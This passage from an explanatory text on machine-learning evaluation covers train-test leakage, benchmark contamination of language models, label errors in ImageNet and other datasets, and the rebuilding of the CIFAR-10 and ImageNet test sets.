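The effect can be much larger. *Eye-Specific Supervision and Fellow-Eye Leakage Audit for Multi-Disease Binocular Fundus Recognition* (2026) cites an earlier study in which splitting brain scans slice by slice inflated the accuracy of classifiers for Alzheimer's and Parkinson's disease by 29% to 55% across four datasets. It also identifies the two eyes of one patient as a group that is easy to overlook.

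Splitting by patient requires knowing which patient each scan came from, and this information can get lost when people copy and merge datasets. *Scores That Hold, Benchmarks That Leak* (2026) traced 201 of the 1,600 test scans in a public benchmark back to the original collection and its patient numbers. For 192 of those, the training set contained another scan of the same patient. The other 1,399 could not be traced, so it is unknown how many of them share a patient with the training set.

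Related examples on both sides of a split are not always a mistake. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, count them as leakage unless the claim is about a population with the same dependence. If a clinic will use the classifier only on follow-up scans of patients it already has on file, putting each patient on only one side of the split would make the score too low. The team has to decide what will be new when people use the model and make the same thing new in the test set.

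### Causes and remedies

Leakage through the split has five common causes.

| Cause | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Exact duplicates | The same photo saved under two names | Delete the copies before splitting |
| Near-duplicates | The same photo, cropped or brightened | Search for very similar pairs, then delete one or keep both on the same side |
| Shared group | Scans of one patient, articles on one event, frames of one video | Put each whole group on one side |
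| Time order | Sales figures for successive days | Train on earlier dates and test on later ones |
| Preprocessing fitted on all the data | Filling gaps with an average over every record | Split first, then compute the average from the training records only |

A random split of time-ordered data lets a model fill in the past instead of predicting the future. If Monday and Wednesday are in the training set and Tuesday is in the test set, a model can estimate Tuesday's sales by averaging the two neighbouring days, even though Wednesday's figure wouldn't be available in real use. A split by date fixes this, but it can still put examples from the same group on both sides. *Learning Sparse Latent Predictive Foundation Model for Multimodal Neuroimaging* (2026) rejects date splits for brain scans because the same patient can have scans before and after the cut-off. A team that wants to predict future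 outcomes for new patients needs to split by both date and patient.

Preprocessing the data before splitting it can leak information about the test set in a less obvious way. Suppose a team has 5,000 laboratory measurements per patient and only 300 patients. It picks the 20 measurements that correlate best with the outcome across all 300, and only then splits the data. Some of the 20 were picked because they happened to correlate with the outcome among the future test patients, so the test score is too high even though no test record is in the training set. Similarly, if a team balances the classes by copying the records of a rare disease several times before splitting, copies of one record land on both sides.

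Barz and Denzler (2019), in *Do we train on test data?*, looked for test images with near-duplicates in the training sets of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two collections of 60,000 tiny photographs each, with 10 and 100 classes. They used a neural network to find the most similar training image for each test image, and one person then inspected the closest pairs. They counted 3.3% of the test images in CIFAR-10 and 10% in CIFAR-100 as duplicates, mostly versions of the same photograph with different colours or cropping. A network called ResNet-110 misclassified none of the CIFAR-10 test images that had a duplicate in the training set, but 5.3% of the full test set. On CIFAR-100 it misclassified 2.9% of the test images with duplicates and 26.1% of the full test set.

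Barz and Denzler then replaced the duplicates with new images from the same source. Across six networks, the error rate rose by an average of 0.41 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 2.73 on CIFAR-100, and the networks' ranking hardly changed. Memorization probably explains only part of the rise, because the new images seem to have been harder than the average test image. On CIFAR-10, ResNet-110 made about 51 more errors after 325 images were replaced, so it got roughly 16% of the replacements wrong, three times its usual error rate.

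Near-duplicates sometimes have little effect on test scores. *Big Transfer (BiT)* (2019), a Google paper on image models trained on up to 300 million pictures, reports that deleting near-duplicates from the test sets barely changed the results. The effect depends on how many test examples have a near-duplicate in the training data and on how often the model would have got those examples wrong without it.

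### Leakage across the sciences

Kapoor and Narayanan found 22 reviews of errors in research that uses machine learning, covering 17 fields. The reviews identified leakage in 294 papers. Kapoor and Narayanan's definition of leakage is broader than the one used here and includes unrepresentative test sets and input variables that give the answer away, such as the use of blood-pressure drugs to predict high blood pressure. They call their count a lower bound, because most reviewers read the papers without checking the code. The survey covers only fields where someone had looked for errors and written about them, so we can't use it to estimate what share of all papers have leakage.

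In their own case study, Kapoor and Narayanan examined 12 papers on predicting civil wars that had published their data and code, and found leakage in four. These were the only four that claimed complex machine-learning models did better than logistic regression, a decades-old statistical method. In one, the researchers had filled in missing values for the training and test data together. Two others incorrectly reused a dataset with filled-in values, and the last used variables that stood in for the outcome. Once they corrected the errors, the advantage vanished in three of the papers. In the other, it shrank from 0.14 to 0.01 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

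### A cleaned split for drug design

To predict how strongly a small molecule, or ligand, will bind to a protein, many chemists train models on PDBbind, a database of protein–ligand complexes with measured binding strengths. They test the models on a separate benchmark called CASF. In *Resolving data bias improves generalization in binding affinity prediction*, Graber, Stockinger and colleagues (2025) compared every PDBbind complex with every CASF complex. About half of the CASF complexes had a close match in PDBbind, with a similar protein, a similar ligand in a similar position and a similar binding strength.

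They removed the matching complexes, which made up 4% of the training data, and another 7.8% to thin out clusters of similar complexes within the training set. Then they retrained several models and tested them again on the 285 complexes of the 2016 benchmark. The table gives the typical error on a logarithmic scale, where an error of 1 means the prediction is off by a factor of ten.

| Method | Error, original training data | Error, cleaned training data |
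|---|---|---|
| Average of the five most similar training complexes | 1.517 | 1.648 |
| Pafnucy, a neural network from 2018 | 1.046 | 1.484 |
| GEMS, Graber and colleagues' own network | 1.223 | 1.308 |

Pafnucy's error grew from a factor of about 11 to a factor of about 30. GenScore, another network, worsened much less, to 1.362. The averaging method in the first row uses no chemistry, yet it was competitive with some published neural networks on the original data.

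Graber and colleagues have good evidence that the models did not get worse simply because they had less training data. Of the 285 test complexes, 144 never had a close match in PDBbind. On these, GEMS did better when trained on the smaller, cleaned set (an error of 1.367) than on the original data (1.483). I would be more cautious about the comparison between GEMS and the other networks, because GEMS also did much worse with the cleaned data at first. Its developers then improved its design, which nobody did for Pafnucy or GenScore.

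There is more than one way to clean such a dataset. *Leak Proof PDBBind* (Li, Guan and colleagues, 2024) sets upper limits on how similar the proteins and ligands in different sets may be, while a program called DataSAIL minimizes the total similarity between the sets. A 2026 *Addendum* to the DataSAIL paper reports a leakage score of 0.428 for the program's best split and 0.448 for Leak Proof PDBBind. DataSAIL's lower score is expected, since the program minimizes this quantity, so the comparison with its other splits is more useful. Leakage was much higher when DataSAIL separated only the proteins (0.545) or only the ligands (0.633), because similar molecules of the other kind still ended up in different sets.

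### Benchmark questions in training text

Language models learn from trillions of words, many of them from the web, where people also post benchmark questions and answers. When those questions get into the training data, the test set overlaps with the training set, as in CIFAR, but there are too many pairs for anyone to check by eye. Researchers usually call this overlap contamination.

Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, tested four base models, which are language models not yet trained to follow instructions. They gave each model a few solved questions and one unsolved one, and let it keep writing after its answer. Some models continued with the next questions from the same test set, including the answers, and one reproduced a misspelling from the original. Qin and colleagues counted a question as leaked only if the model reproduced the whole question, any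 answer options and the reference answer word for word. They then recomputed each model's average over 20 benchmarks with every leaked question marked wrong.

| Base model | HumanEval leaked | GSM8K leaked | OpenBookQA leaked | Average score | Average with leaked questions marked wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9.1% | 0.8% | 0.0% | 77.95 | 76.48 |
| Hy3-preview | 6.7% | 5.1% | 0.0% | 79.86 | 78.55 |
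| MiMo-V2.5 | 73.8% | 4.4% | 0.0% | 80.01 | 75.03 |
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 96.3% | 80.1% | 85.4% | 85.17 | 68.55 |

GSM8K consists of school mathematics problems, and OpenBookQA of elementary science questions. ERNIE-5.5-Flash, which Baidu's *ERNIE 5.5 Flash Base* (2026) introduced in November 2026, fell from first place to last in the corrected scores, which are probably too harsh on it. Its HumanEval score dropped from 100 to 3.66, and a model of its size could surely solve more than 4% of those programming problems without having seen them. The corrected scores may also be too generous in some cases, because the method misses any leaked question that the model doesn't write out.

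Contamination also affects the strongest models. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) recommends no longer using a popular set of programming tasks taken from open-source projects. Every leading model that OpenAI tested could reproduce the original human-written fix, or details of the problem word for word, for at least some tasks.

The effect of overlap between training and test data on scores depends on the amount of exposure. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) trained small language models on text mixed with 0 to 3,162 copies of a mathematics test. The extra copies raised scores, but the gains disappeared on reworded problems and on problems with different numbers, so the models had memorized the answers without getting better at mathematics. In a milder case, *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training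 Data* (2026) removed every training document that shared a run of 13 words with a benchmark (0.13% of the documents) and retrained a model with 1.34 billion parameters. Accuracy changed by no more than it does between two training runs of the same model. A few stray overlaps in a large corpus may therefore be harmless, but including a whole test set with its answers inflates scores.

The remedies are the same as for other datasets. Developers can deduplicate, removing matching text before training. Testers can split by date, using questions written after the training data ends, or keep the questions private.

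### Standard, random and deliberately hard splits

Language researchers have debated the related question of whether everyone should keep using one fixed split or make new ones. Gorman and Bedrick (2019), in *We need to talk about standard splits*, retrained six part-of-speech taggers and found that the published ranking held up on the standard split of *Wall Street Journal* articles. Most of the ranking also held up on 20 random splits, but the Stanford tagger, which was significantly better than the LAPOS tagger on the standard split, was significantly better on only one of the random splits. On a re-annotated version of the articles, the Stanford tagger was worse than LAPOS on 14 of 20 splits. Gorman and Bedrick concluded that researchers should test new systems on several random splits.

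Accuracy was slightly higher on the random splits. The paper attributes this to shuffling by sentence, which put sentences from the same article on both sides. In the standard split, "asbestos" appears 15 times in a single training article and only once in the test set. Shuffling sentences spreads such words more evenly, so fewer words in the test set are new to the tagger. Shuffling whole articles would have kept each article on one side.

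Søgaard and colleagues replied that random splits are too optimistic, citing the seven tasks where systems did worse on new samples of text. They also tried two deliberately hard splits, one that put the longest sentences in the test set and another, called adversarial, that chose test sentences as different as possible from the training sentences. The average squared difference from the score on new samples was 0.030 for random splits, 0.015 for splits by length and 0.011 for adversarial ones. They recommend collecting several independent test sets, or using hard splits where that isn't possible.

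The evidence for the second recommendation is thin. Two of the seven tasks, both using the same language model on sentences from books, account for almost 90% of the random splits' total squared difference. On the other five tasks, splits by length were further off than random ones, and adversarial splits were only slightly closer. Hard splits were too optimistic on more than half of the tasks and too pessimistic on others.

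A model's score on a hard split depends heavily on how the split's designer defines hard. Godbole and Jia (2022), in *Benchmarking Long-tail Generalization with Likelihood Splits*, built a test set from the sentences that a language model rated least probable. On a task of turning questions into database queries, T5-base got 78.6% on a random split and 66.0% on theirs. On the same data, it got 60.1% when the test queries had structures missing from the training set, and 50.0% when the test set contained the longest questions. None of these figures estimates how often T5-base would be right for real users, and Godbole and Jia offer their split as a complement to random ones.

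Much of the disagreement goes away once we ask what each split is for.

| Split | Question it can answer |
|---|---|
| Standard | How does this system compare with published results on exactly the same examples? |
| Repeated random | Would the ranking hold for another draw from the same pool? |
| By group or date | How well will the system do on new patients, new articles or later days like those in the pool? |
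| Deliberately hard | How much does accuracy fall when the inputs differ in a particular way? |
| Newly collected test set | How well does the system do on the source of the new examples? |

Gorman and Bedrick asked whether one tagger is really better than another, and repeated random splits suit that question if each article stays on one side of the split. Søgaard and colleagues asked how well a tagger will work on text from outside the corpus. Dividing the existing articles differently cannot settle that, but a new sample of about a thousand independent examples can.

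## Wrong labels and the filtering of examples

A new sample can't serve as a test set until every example has a label, and some of the labels will be wrong. The hospital takes its labels from its own database. People who collect photographs from the web usually pay strangers to check them, and how they organize the checking affects both which labels are wrong and which photographs stay in the set.

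### How ImageNet's makers collected its pictures

ImageNet is a large collection of photographs sorted under nouns from WordNet, a lexical database of English. As the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) notes, people who mention ImageNet usually mean the part used in a 2012 competition. That part has 1,000 classes, over a million training images and 50,000 images that the organizers named the validation set. The labels of the competition's test images are not public, so in practice researchers use the validation set as a test set and report accuracy on it.

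*From ImageNet to Image Classification* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2020) describes how ImageNet's makers built the dataset. They searched for each class's name and synonyms on several search engines and in several languages, and also added the broader category to the query ("whippet dog" as well as "whippet"). The class they searched for became the proposed label for each picture returned. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, then saw a grid of pictures with a description of one class. They were told to tick every picture that contained such an object, ignoring clutter and obstructions. A picture stayed in the collection only if a large enough majority ticked it.

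Every step affected what the test set contains. The class list came from a dictionary, so some classes, such as "sunglass" and "sunglasses", are impossible to tell apart in a photograph. The pictures came from search engines and were labeled with the search query, so a picture that didn't match the query had a wrong label unless the workers caught it.

The workers were poorly placed to catch wrong labels, because they saw one proposed label at a time and didn't know what the other 999 classes were. A photograph of a feather boa looks acceptable as a "quill" to someone who doesn't know that "feather boa" is also an option. Most people also can't tell apart the 24 breeds of terrier in ImageNet. *Leveraging Human-Machine Interactions for Computer Vision Dataset Quality Enhancement* (2024) reports that ecologists later checked 13,450 of the validation images, mostly of wild animals, and found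 12% of the labels wrong. In some classes, more than 90% were wrong.

The majority vote also removed correctly labelled pictures that people found hard to recognize, so the test set is probably easier than the search results it came from. Researchers later matched new pictures to old ones by selection frequency, the fraction of workers who accept a proposed label.

*ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), the organizers' account, reports that the key lesson from five years of the challenge was that tasks for human workers must be "exceptionally well-designed".

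### Pictures with more than one right answer

To check how well the workers' question had filtered out wrong labels, Tsipras and colleagues picked ten validation images at random from each class, 10,000 in all. For each image, they combined the five best guesses of ten models with the ImageNet label, which gave about 14 possible labels. Nine workers then answered the original yes-or-no question for each label. For nearly 40% of the images, they accepted some other label at least as often as the ImageNet one. Even when an image seemed to contain a single object, they often accepted as many as ten classes.

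In the next stage, workers saw the plausible labels for an image side by side. They chose one label for each distinct object and said which object was the main one. They accepted far fewer labels than before, which means much of the confusion had come from asking about one label at a time. More than a fifth of the images (2,156) contained objects from at least two classes. In 650 of those, most workers picked a main object that didn't match the ImageNet label.

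A single label per image makes models look worse than they are. Tsipras and colleagues found that accuracy was roughly ten percentage points lower on images with several objects, but the gap almost vanished when they accepted the name of any object in the picture as correct.

But models also benefited from quirks in the labels. On the 650 images where people disagreed with ImageNet about the main object, models predicted the ImageNet label much more often than they would have by choosing at random among the objects. For example, pictures labelled "pickelhaube", a spiked German helmet, usually show a soldier whose uniform is more prominent, and "military uniform" is also a class. A model can learn that such pictures are labelled "pickelhaube", which raises its ImageNet score but may not help it elsewhere.

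### How a model can beat a perfect one

Suppose 50 of the hospital's 1,000 test records have the wrong label. These patients did return within 30 days, but to a hospital in another county, so the database lists them as not returning. A perfect classifier predicts a return for all 50, and the test counts these predictions as errors, so the classifier's measured accuracy is 95%.

The training records have the same fault. Another classifier learns from them that people who live near the county line don't return. It reproduces the wrong label for 40 of the 50 mislabeled patients and gets 920 of the other 950 right, so it scores 960 out of 1,000, or 96%. Its true accuracy is 93%, because it is right about 930 patients: those 920 and the remaining 10 mislabeled ones.

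In general, let w be the share of wrong labels, e the model's error rate on correctly labelled examples and c the share of wrong labels it reproduces. Then

measured accuracy = (1 − w)(1 − e) + w × c

and the model overtakes a perfect one when w × c is larger than (1 − w) × e. Here that is 0.04 against 0.03.

This happens only when the mistakes are systematic and also occur in the training data. If the 50 wrong labels were random typing errors, no classifier could predict them. The second classifier would match about two of them and score 92%, three points behind the perfect one. Correcting a share w of the labels can change the gap between two models by at most 2w, so if 5% of the labels are wrong, correcting them cannot reverse a lead of more than ten points.

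### Relabelling ImageNet

Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020), in *Are we done with ImageNet?*, relabelled the 50,000 images to see how much of the recent progress was real. They used six models to suggest labels, which covered 97% of those that five experts had given to 256 trial images. They kept the ImageNet label where all the models agreed with it, which left 24,889 images for people to check. Five raters judged up to eight labels for an image at once, so they could compare them. A prediction counts as correct if it matches any label kept for the image.

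By this standard, the original labels are right for 90.02% of the images. The two best single models scored 90.55% and 90.54%, so they matched the raters' judgments slightly more often than the labels they were trained on did. Progress also looked slower on the new labels, especially among the better models. Each point gained on the original labels came with 0.86 points on the new ones among the less accurate half of the models, and with 0.51 points among the more accurate half. The best model, Noisy Student, led the runner-up, BiT-L, by 0.83 points on the original labels and by 0.01 points on the new ones.

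Beyer and colleagues attribute part of this to models exploiting the labelling procedure. Pictures in the "desktop computer" class usually also show a monitor, a keyboard and a desk, all of which are ImageNet classes. A model that picked one of the valid labels at random would match the ImageNet label about 30% of the time, but the two strongest models they examined on this class both matched it 71.1% of the time. A model that always named the most prominent object could also beat random choice without exploiting anything, so the comparison is a little unfair to the models. The 650 images from Tsipras and colleagues are better evidence, because their ImageNet labels did not match what people saw as the main object.

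### Errors in ten test sets

Other well-known datasets also contain wrong labels. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, searched the test data of ten such datasets, including ImageNet. Checking every label by hand would have cost too much, so they used an algorithm that flags an example when a model trained without it confidently predicts a class other than its label. Five workers then reviewed each flagged example, or a random sample of the flagged examples for two very large datasets. Northcutt and colleagues counted a label as wrong if fewer than three of the five workers accepted it.

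| Dataset | Contents | Flagged labels that people judged wrong | Estimated share of wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Handwritten digits | 15% | 0.15% |
| CIFAR-10 | Small photographs | 20% | 0.54% |
| 20news | Newsgroup posts | 88% | 1.09% |
| AudioSet | Sound clips | 90% | 1.35% |
| Caltech-256 | Photographs | 19% | 1.54% |
| IMDB | Film reviews | 55% | 2.90% |
| Amazon Reviews | Product reviews | 73% | 3.90% |
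| ImageNet | Photographs | 54% | 5.83% |
| CIFAR-100 | Small photographs | 26% | 5.85% |
| QuickDraw | Doodles | 75% | 10.12% |

The average is 3.3%, which is a minimum because the workers never saw unflagged examples. Experts therefore checked one unflagged ImageNet image from each class, taking 13 times as long per image as the workers, and found a problem with 16% of them. Northcutt and colleagues used this result to estimate that the true rate for ImageNet is near 20%. But in more than half of the unflagged images with problems, the ImageNet label and another label both fitted. The ImageNet label is incomplete in those cases, not wrong, and leaving them out lowers the estimate to about 9%.

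Correcting the labels barely changed the overall ranking of 34 ImageNet models, but it changed the ranking greatly on the 1,428 images for which the workers had agreed on a different label. On those images, NASNet-large ranked first by the original labels and 29th by the corrected ones. ResNet-18, a much smaller network, rose from last place to first, with 82.4% accuracy against NASNet-large's 66.3%. Northcutt and colleagues suggest that larger models learn the labellers' systematic mistakes more thoroughly.

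The ranking may favour models that resemble ResNet-50, because the images came from a search that used that network to find labels that looked wrong. It is also sensitive to things other than model size, since two versions of ResNet-50 from different software libraries finished 2nd and 28th.

The other problem is how common wrong labels must be before the overall ranking changes. Northcutt and colleagues report that ResNet-18 would overtake ResNet-50 if mislabelled images made up 9% of the test set instead of 2.9%. That is hard to reconcile with their published accuracies. ResNet-18 was 8.7 points ahead on the mislabelled images, but ResNet-50 was around six points ahead on ordinary ones, so the two should have equal overall accuracy only when about 40% of the images are mislabelled.

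*Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026) gives better evidence about rankings because its relabelling was more thorough. Seven trained annotators went through all 50,000 images, studying related classes together and consulting model suggestions. They found that about 12% of the original labels are wrong, including those of the 3.8% of images that show no ImageNet object. They also found that a third of the images have several valid labels, though this share depends on how closely people look. The annotators first marked every visible object, then only those that stand out at first glance. Earlier studies had put the share at 11% to 22%.

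The table gives the accuracy of five of their models on images that contain an ImageNet object. The last column covers the 2,763 images whose only valid label differs from the original.

| Model | Original labels | New labels | New labels, images whose old label was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 72.5% | 77.6% | 46.1% |
| Gemma 4 | 69.5% | 74.9% | 45.9% |
| SigLIP2-g | 86.7% | 89.0% | 42.6% |
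| DINOv3 | 86.5% | 87.7% | 35.9% |
| EVA-02 | 91.3% | 91.4% | 35.6% |

GPT-5.4 and Gemma 4 are general-purpose models that answer questions about pictures. EVA-02, which learned from ImageNet's own labels, gained almost nothing from the correction and did worst where the old labels were wrong, as we would expect if it had learned some of the mistakes. This result doesn't depend on which images an algorithm flagged. But the general-purpose models gained partly because the new scoring accepts any valid object in the picture.

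EVA-02 was far enough ahead to stay in first place, but the order changed lower down, where models were closer together. EffNetV2, another network that learned from ImageNet's labels, fell from third to fifth of the ten models.

### Faulty questions and tests since 2025

Benchmarks for language models have similar faults. Their equivalent of a label is an answer key, a grading program or, for coding tasks, a set of automated tests that the model's code must pass.

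*Jais 3* (2026), a report on an Arabic language model, describes an audit that removed 3,634 of 69,168 benchmark questions (5.3%). The share removed ranged from 0.6% on a set of cultural questions to 18.2% on a set of medical ones. Translated benchmarks are especially prone to faults, because a translation can change which answer is correct.

For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), experts examined 152 cases from three benchmarks built from public sources. They attributed 148 to faults in the benchmark or its grading program and four to the model. Excluding the flawed questions and repairing the grading raised average accuracy over four attempts by 46 percentage points. On the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-written questions, GPT-5.6 Sol rose from 47.3% to 78.7% and Claude Fable 5 from 47.0% to 75.7%, which widened the gap between them from 0.3 to 3 points.

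Coding benchmarks have been hard to repair. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 programming tasks that people screened for faults in 2024. OpenAI, which created it, later re-examined 138 tasks that its model o3 hadn't consistently solved and found material problems in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them, or at least 16% of the whole benchmark. OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement in February 2026, but by July OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026) estimated that about 30% of its tasks were broken too. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* attributes this to the tasks' origin in real software projects, which made some of them too strict, too vague or misleading. If most of the broken tasks reject good solutions, a perfect programmer would score not much above 70%.

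Some tests require a name or file path that the task description never gives, and a model that has memorized the original project can do better on them. Ding (2026), in *What the Specification Did Not Say*, looked for such tests in SWE-Milestone, a benchmark with 98 graded stages of software development, and found at least one in 25 of the stages. Units of code that depended on an unstated name failed in 80.6% of runs, against 48.4% for comparable units. Removing the affected tests didn't change the leaderboard's ranking, but Ding found that these tests favour agents that reproduce the original project's names. In four other benchmarks, a third or more of the tasks were affected where the descriptions came from release notes or AI-written summaries, and almost none where people had screened the tasks or written them to fit the tests.

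### Does cleaning make a test set less representative?

Doubtful examples are often just hard ones, and deleting hard examples from a test set leads to an overestimate of how well the model will do on real cases.

Suppose two doctors reread the hospital's 1,000 test records and set aside 100 with doubtful labels. Twenty of these labels are wrong, and the other 80 are correct but belong to unusual patients. The classifier is right for 95% of the 900 clear records and 60% of the doubtful ones, so its true accuracy is 91.5%. The table compares the team's options.

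| Treatment of the 100 doubtful records | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|
| Leave them as they are | 91.1% |
| Correct the 20 wrong labels | 91.5% |
| Delete all 100 | 95.0% |

Deleting the flagged records removes an error of 0.4 points but introduces one of 3.5 points. The result would be different if nearly all the flagged records were wrong, as in the physics audit, so it matters what proportion of them are wrong.

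The proportion of flagged labels that are actually wrong is often low. In Northcutt and colleagues' audit, people judged only about half of the flagged labels wrong, averaged over the ten datasets. Experts reviewed 462 flagged questions for *IslamicTurathBench* (2026), a benchmark on Islamic scholarship, and corrected 112. They found nothing wrong with the other 350, so deleting every flagged question would have removed 350 sound ones.

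The ImageNet relabellings show the same problem. Beyer and colleagues discarded 3,163 images because their procedure left those images without a label. Volkov and colleagues, who looked longer, found only 1,886 images without a valid label. If the second count is right, at least 1,277 of the discarded images, or 40%, showed something from the 1,000 classes. Those are presumably among the harder images in the set.

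Auditors can also introduce bias through their choice of which items to check. They usually start with items that models got wrong, which is efficient but can push scores only upward, because faulty questions that count against a model are removed while those where its wrong answer matches a wrong key stay in. *Jais 3* reduces this bias by reviewing any question that at least one of several models failed, but this still misses questions on which all the models match the wrong key. *Shaping the Document, Not the Model* (2026) found 79 defective items among 1,033 by inspecting disagreements, but kept them all, noting that such a search selects on the outcome and that deleting the items would have increased its own method's lead on one model.

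The objection therefore holds against deletion but not against correction, because correcting a label keeps the example and its difficulty in the sample. Some items can't be corrected, such as a question with no right answer, and deleting them does no harm if nobody would ask such questions in real use. Correction also risks introducing new flaws. *AI-Enabled Quality Assurance for Multiple-Choice Assessment Items* (2026) describes an experiment in which language models rewrote flawed questions from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. The share with two or more flaws fell from 97% to between 64% and 68%, but an automated checker found new flaws in more than half of the rewritten questions. The checker makes many mistakes, so the exact figures are unreliable, but the questions clearly still needed a human editor.

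Automated checks can't replace a full review either. *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes* (2026) compared several warning signs with experts' verdicts on 373 questions from MMLU, a general-knowledge benchmark. Each sign flagged two to four of the nine questions the experts considered flawed.

Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, wants every leaderboard to publish its audit results and a second score on any cleaner subset. Readers could then see how much the cleaning changed the results. Auditing a random sample of items would also help, because experts would see the passes as well as the failures. If they check 500 random questions and find 5% faulty, the standard error of that figure is about one percentage point. This is precise enough to distinguish a benchmark like the Arabic cultural questions, with 0.6% removed, from one like the medical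 questions, with 18.2% removed.

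## Rebuilding the ImageNet and CIFAR-10 test sets

Dataset replication means making a new test set by repeating the procedure that produced an old one, and it can show how much a test set's construction affects scores. If the procedure were fully reproducible, each model would get about the same score on both sets. In the best-known attempt, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, 2019) tested 34 models on a rebuilt CIFAR-10 test set and 67 on a rebuilt ImageNet test set. Every model scored lower on the new images than on the originals.

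### Copying the original procedure

CIFAR-10's pictures came from Tiny Images, a collection of 80 million small images found by typing about 75,000 nouns into search engines. Recht and colleagues traced each CIFAR-10 picture back to its noun. The 25 most common nouns in each class accounted for more than 95% of the dataset. Some were unexpected, such as "stealth bomber", the most common noun for "airplane". They collected new pictures for the same nouns in the same proportions. One author selected images using the instruction sheet given to the original student labellers, and another checked the choices. They also removed near-duplicates of CIFAR-10 pictures, and they ran no models on the images until the set was finished. The new test set, CIFAR-10.1, has 2,000 images.

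To match ImageNet's validation set, which came almost entirely from the photo-sharing site Flickr, they searched Flickr for each class's synonyms. They started with photos from July 11, 2012, the day after ImageNet's final data release, because searching the original period might have turned up only images that ImageNet's makers had left behind. They sorted the results by upload date because Flickr's relevance ranking might use models trained on ImageNet. The searches returned 208,145 candidates.

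At least ten workers on Mechanical Turk then judged each image, in grids of 48, following nearly the same instructions as ImageNet's original workers. Recht and colleagues hid some original validation images in every grid to measure the selection frequency of old and new images with the same workers. For each class, they sorted the old images into five bands of selection frequency and drew ten new images in the same proportions. This is statistic matching, which means choosing examples so that a measured property has the same distribution as in the old dataset. Finally, they reviewed all 10,000 images by hand, replacing bad ones over 33 rounds.

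The sizes of the new test sets were a compromise. With 2,000 images, a measured accuracy of 90% has a 95% confidence interval of about 88.6% to 91.3%, and with 10,000 the interval extends at most about one point on either side. Larger sets would have narrowed these intervals, but would have required accepting more doubtful images or searching a longer period, either of which could have made the new sets less like the old ones.

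### Lower scores in almost the same order

The table gives results for a few of the models.

| Test set | Model | Original accuracy | New accuracy | Drop (points) | Original rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | PyramidNet with AutoAugment | 98.4% | 95.5% | 2.9 | 1 | 1 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-110 | 93.5% | 85.2% | 8.3 | 23 | 24 |
| CIFAR-10 | Random features (not a deep network) | 83.3% | 67.9% | 15.4 | 34 | 34 |
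| ImageNet | PNASNet-large | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 | 1 | 3 |
| ImageNet | NASNet-A-large | 82.5% | 72.2% | 10.3 | 4 | 1 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-50 | 76.1% | 63.3% | 12.8 | 37 | 39 |
| ImageNet | AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 | 64 | 64 |

Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10, and by about 11 to 14 points on ImageNet for nearly all the neural networks. ImageNet researchers also use a looser measure, which counts a prediction as correct if the right label is among the model's five best guesses. By that measure, the best model's accuracy fell from 96% to 90%. The winner of the 2013 ImageNet competition had reached 89% on the original data, so the drop was equivalent to about five years of progress.

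The ranking hardly changed. No model moved more than four places on CIFAR-10 or five on ImageNet, and the changes at the top of the ImageNet list were between models less than half a point apart. Recht and colleagues could predict a model's new accuracy from its old one with a straight line, with both accuracies in percent:

CIFAR-10: new accuracy = 1.69 × original accuracy − 72.7

ImageNet: new accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2

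By the first formula, models that scored 90% and 95% on the old CIFAR-10 test set would score about 79% and 88% on the new one, so a five-point lead would grow to more than eight points.

### Three possible sources of the gap

Let L_S be a model's error rate on the original test set S, and L_D its error rate on D, the population that S came from. Let L_S′ and L_D′ be the same quantities for the new test set S′ and its population D′. Recht and colleagues divide the difference between the two measured error rates into three parts:

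L_S − L_S′ = (L_S − L_D) + (L_D − L_D′) + (L_D′ − L_S′)

The first bracket is the adaptivity gap, which arises when developers tune the model on the original test images. The second is the distribution gap, the difference in difficulty between the two populations. The third is the generalization gap, the sampling error of the new test set.

Sampling error is far too small to explain the drops in accuracy. Even a 99.99% confidence interval for a test set of 10,000 images extends at most two percentage points on either side, while the ImageNet models lost around 11.

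It is harder to rule out adaptive overfitting, in which scores become inflated because developers repeatedly choose or tune models on the same held-out set. Researchers had compared their models on the original test images for years. Recht and colleagues reasoned that later models had gone through more rounds of such tuning, so adaptive overfitting would inflate their scores more. Gains on the old set would then bring smaller gains on the new one, and the fitted slope would be below 1. The slopes for both datasets were above 1, so they concluded that adaptive overfitting was an unlikely explanation. They acknowledge that the slope would not show tuning that had inflated every model's score by the same amount.

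The slopes also depend on the scale. For a model that is already right 98% of the time, a slightly harder test set costs only a few points, because most images are still easy for it. Recht and colleagues offer a simple model of this. Each image has a difficulty τ, which follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², and a classifier of skill s gets the image right with probability Φ(s − τ), where Φ is the cumulative normal curve. Its accuracy on the whole test set is then

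accuracy = Φ( (s − μ) / √(σ² + 1) )

If we undo Φ to convert each accuracy to the matching point on the normal curve, a harder test set with the same spread of difficulty lowers every classifier's score by the same amount. The best CIFAR-10 network drops from 2.14 to 1.70 on this scale. The same drop would lower the weakest CIFAR-10 model's accuracy from 83.3% to about 70%, and its actual new accuracy was 67.9%. So we would expect most of the 1.69 slope if the new pictures were equally harder for every model.

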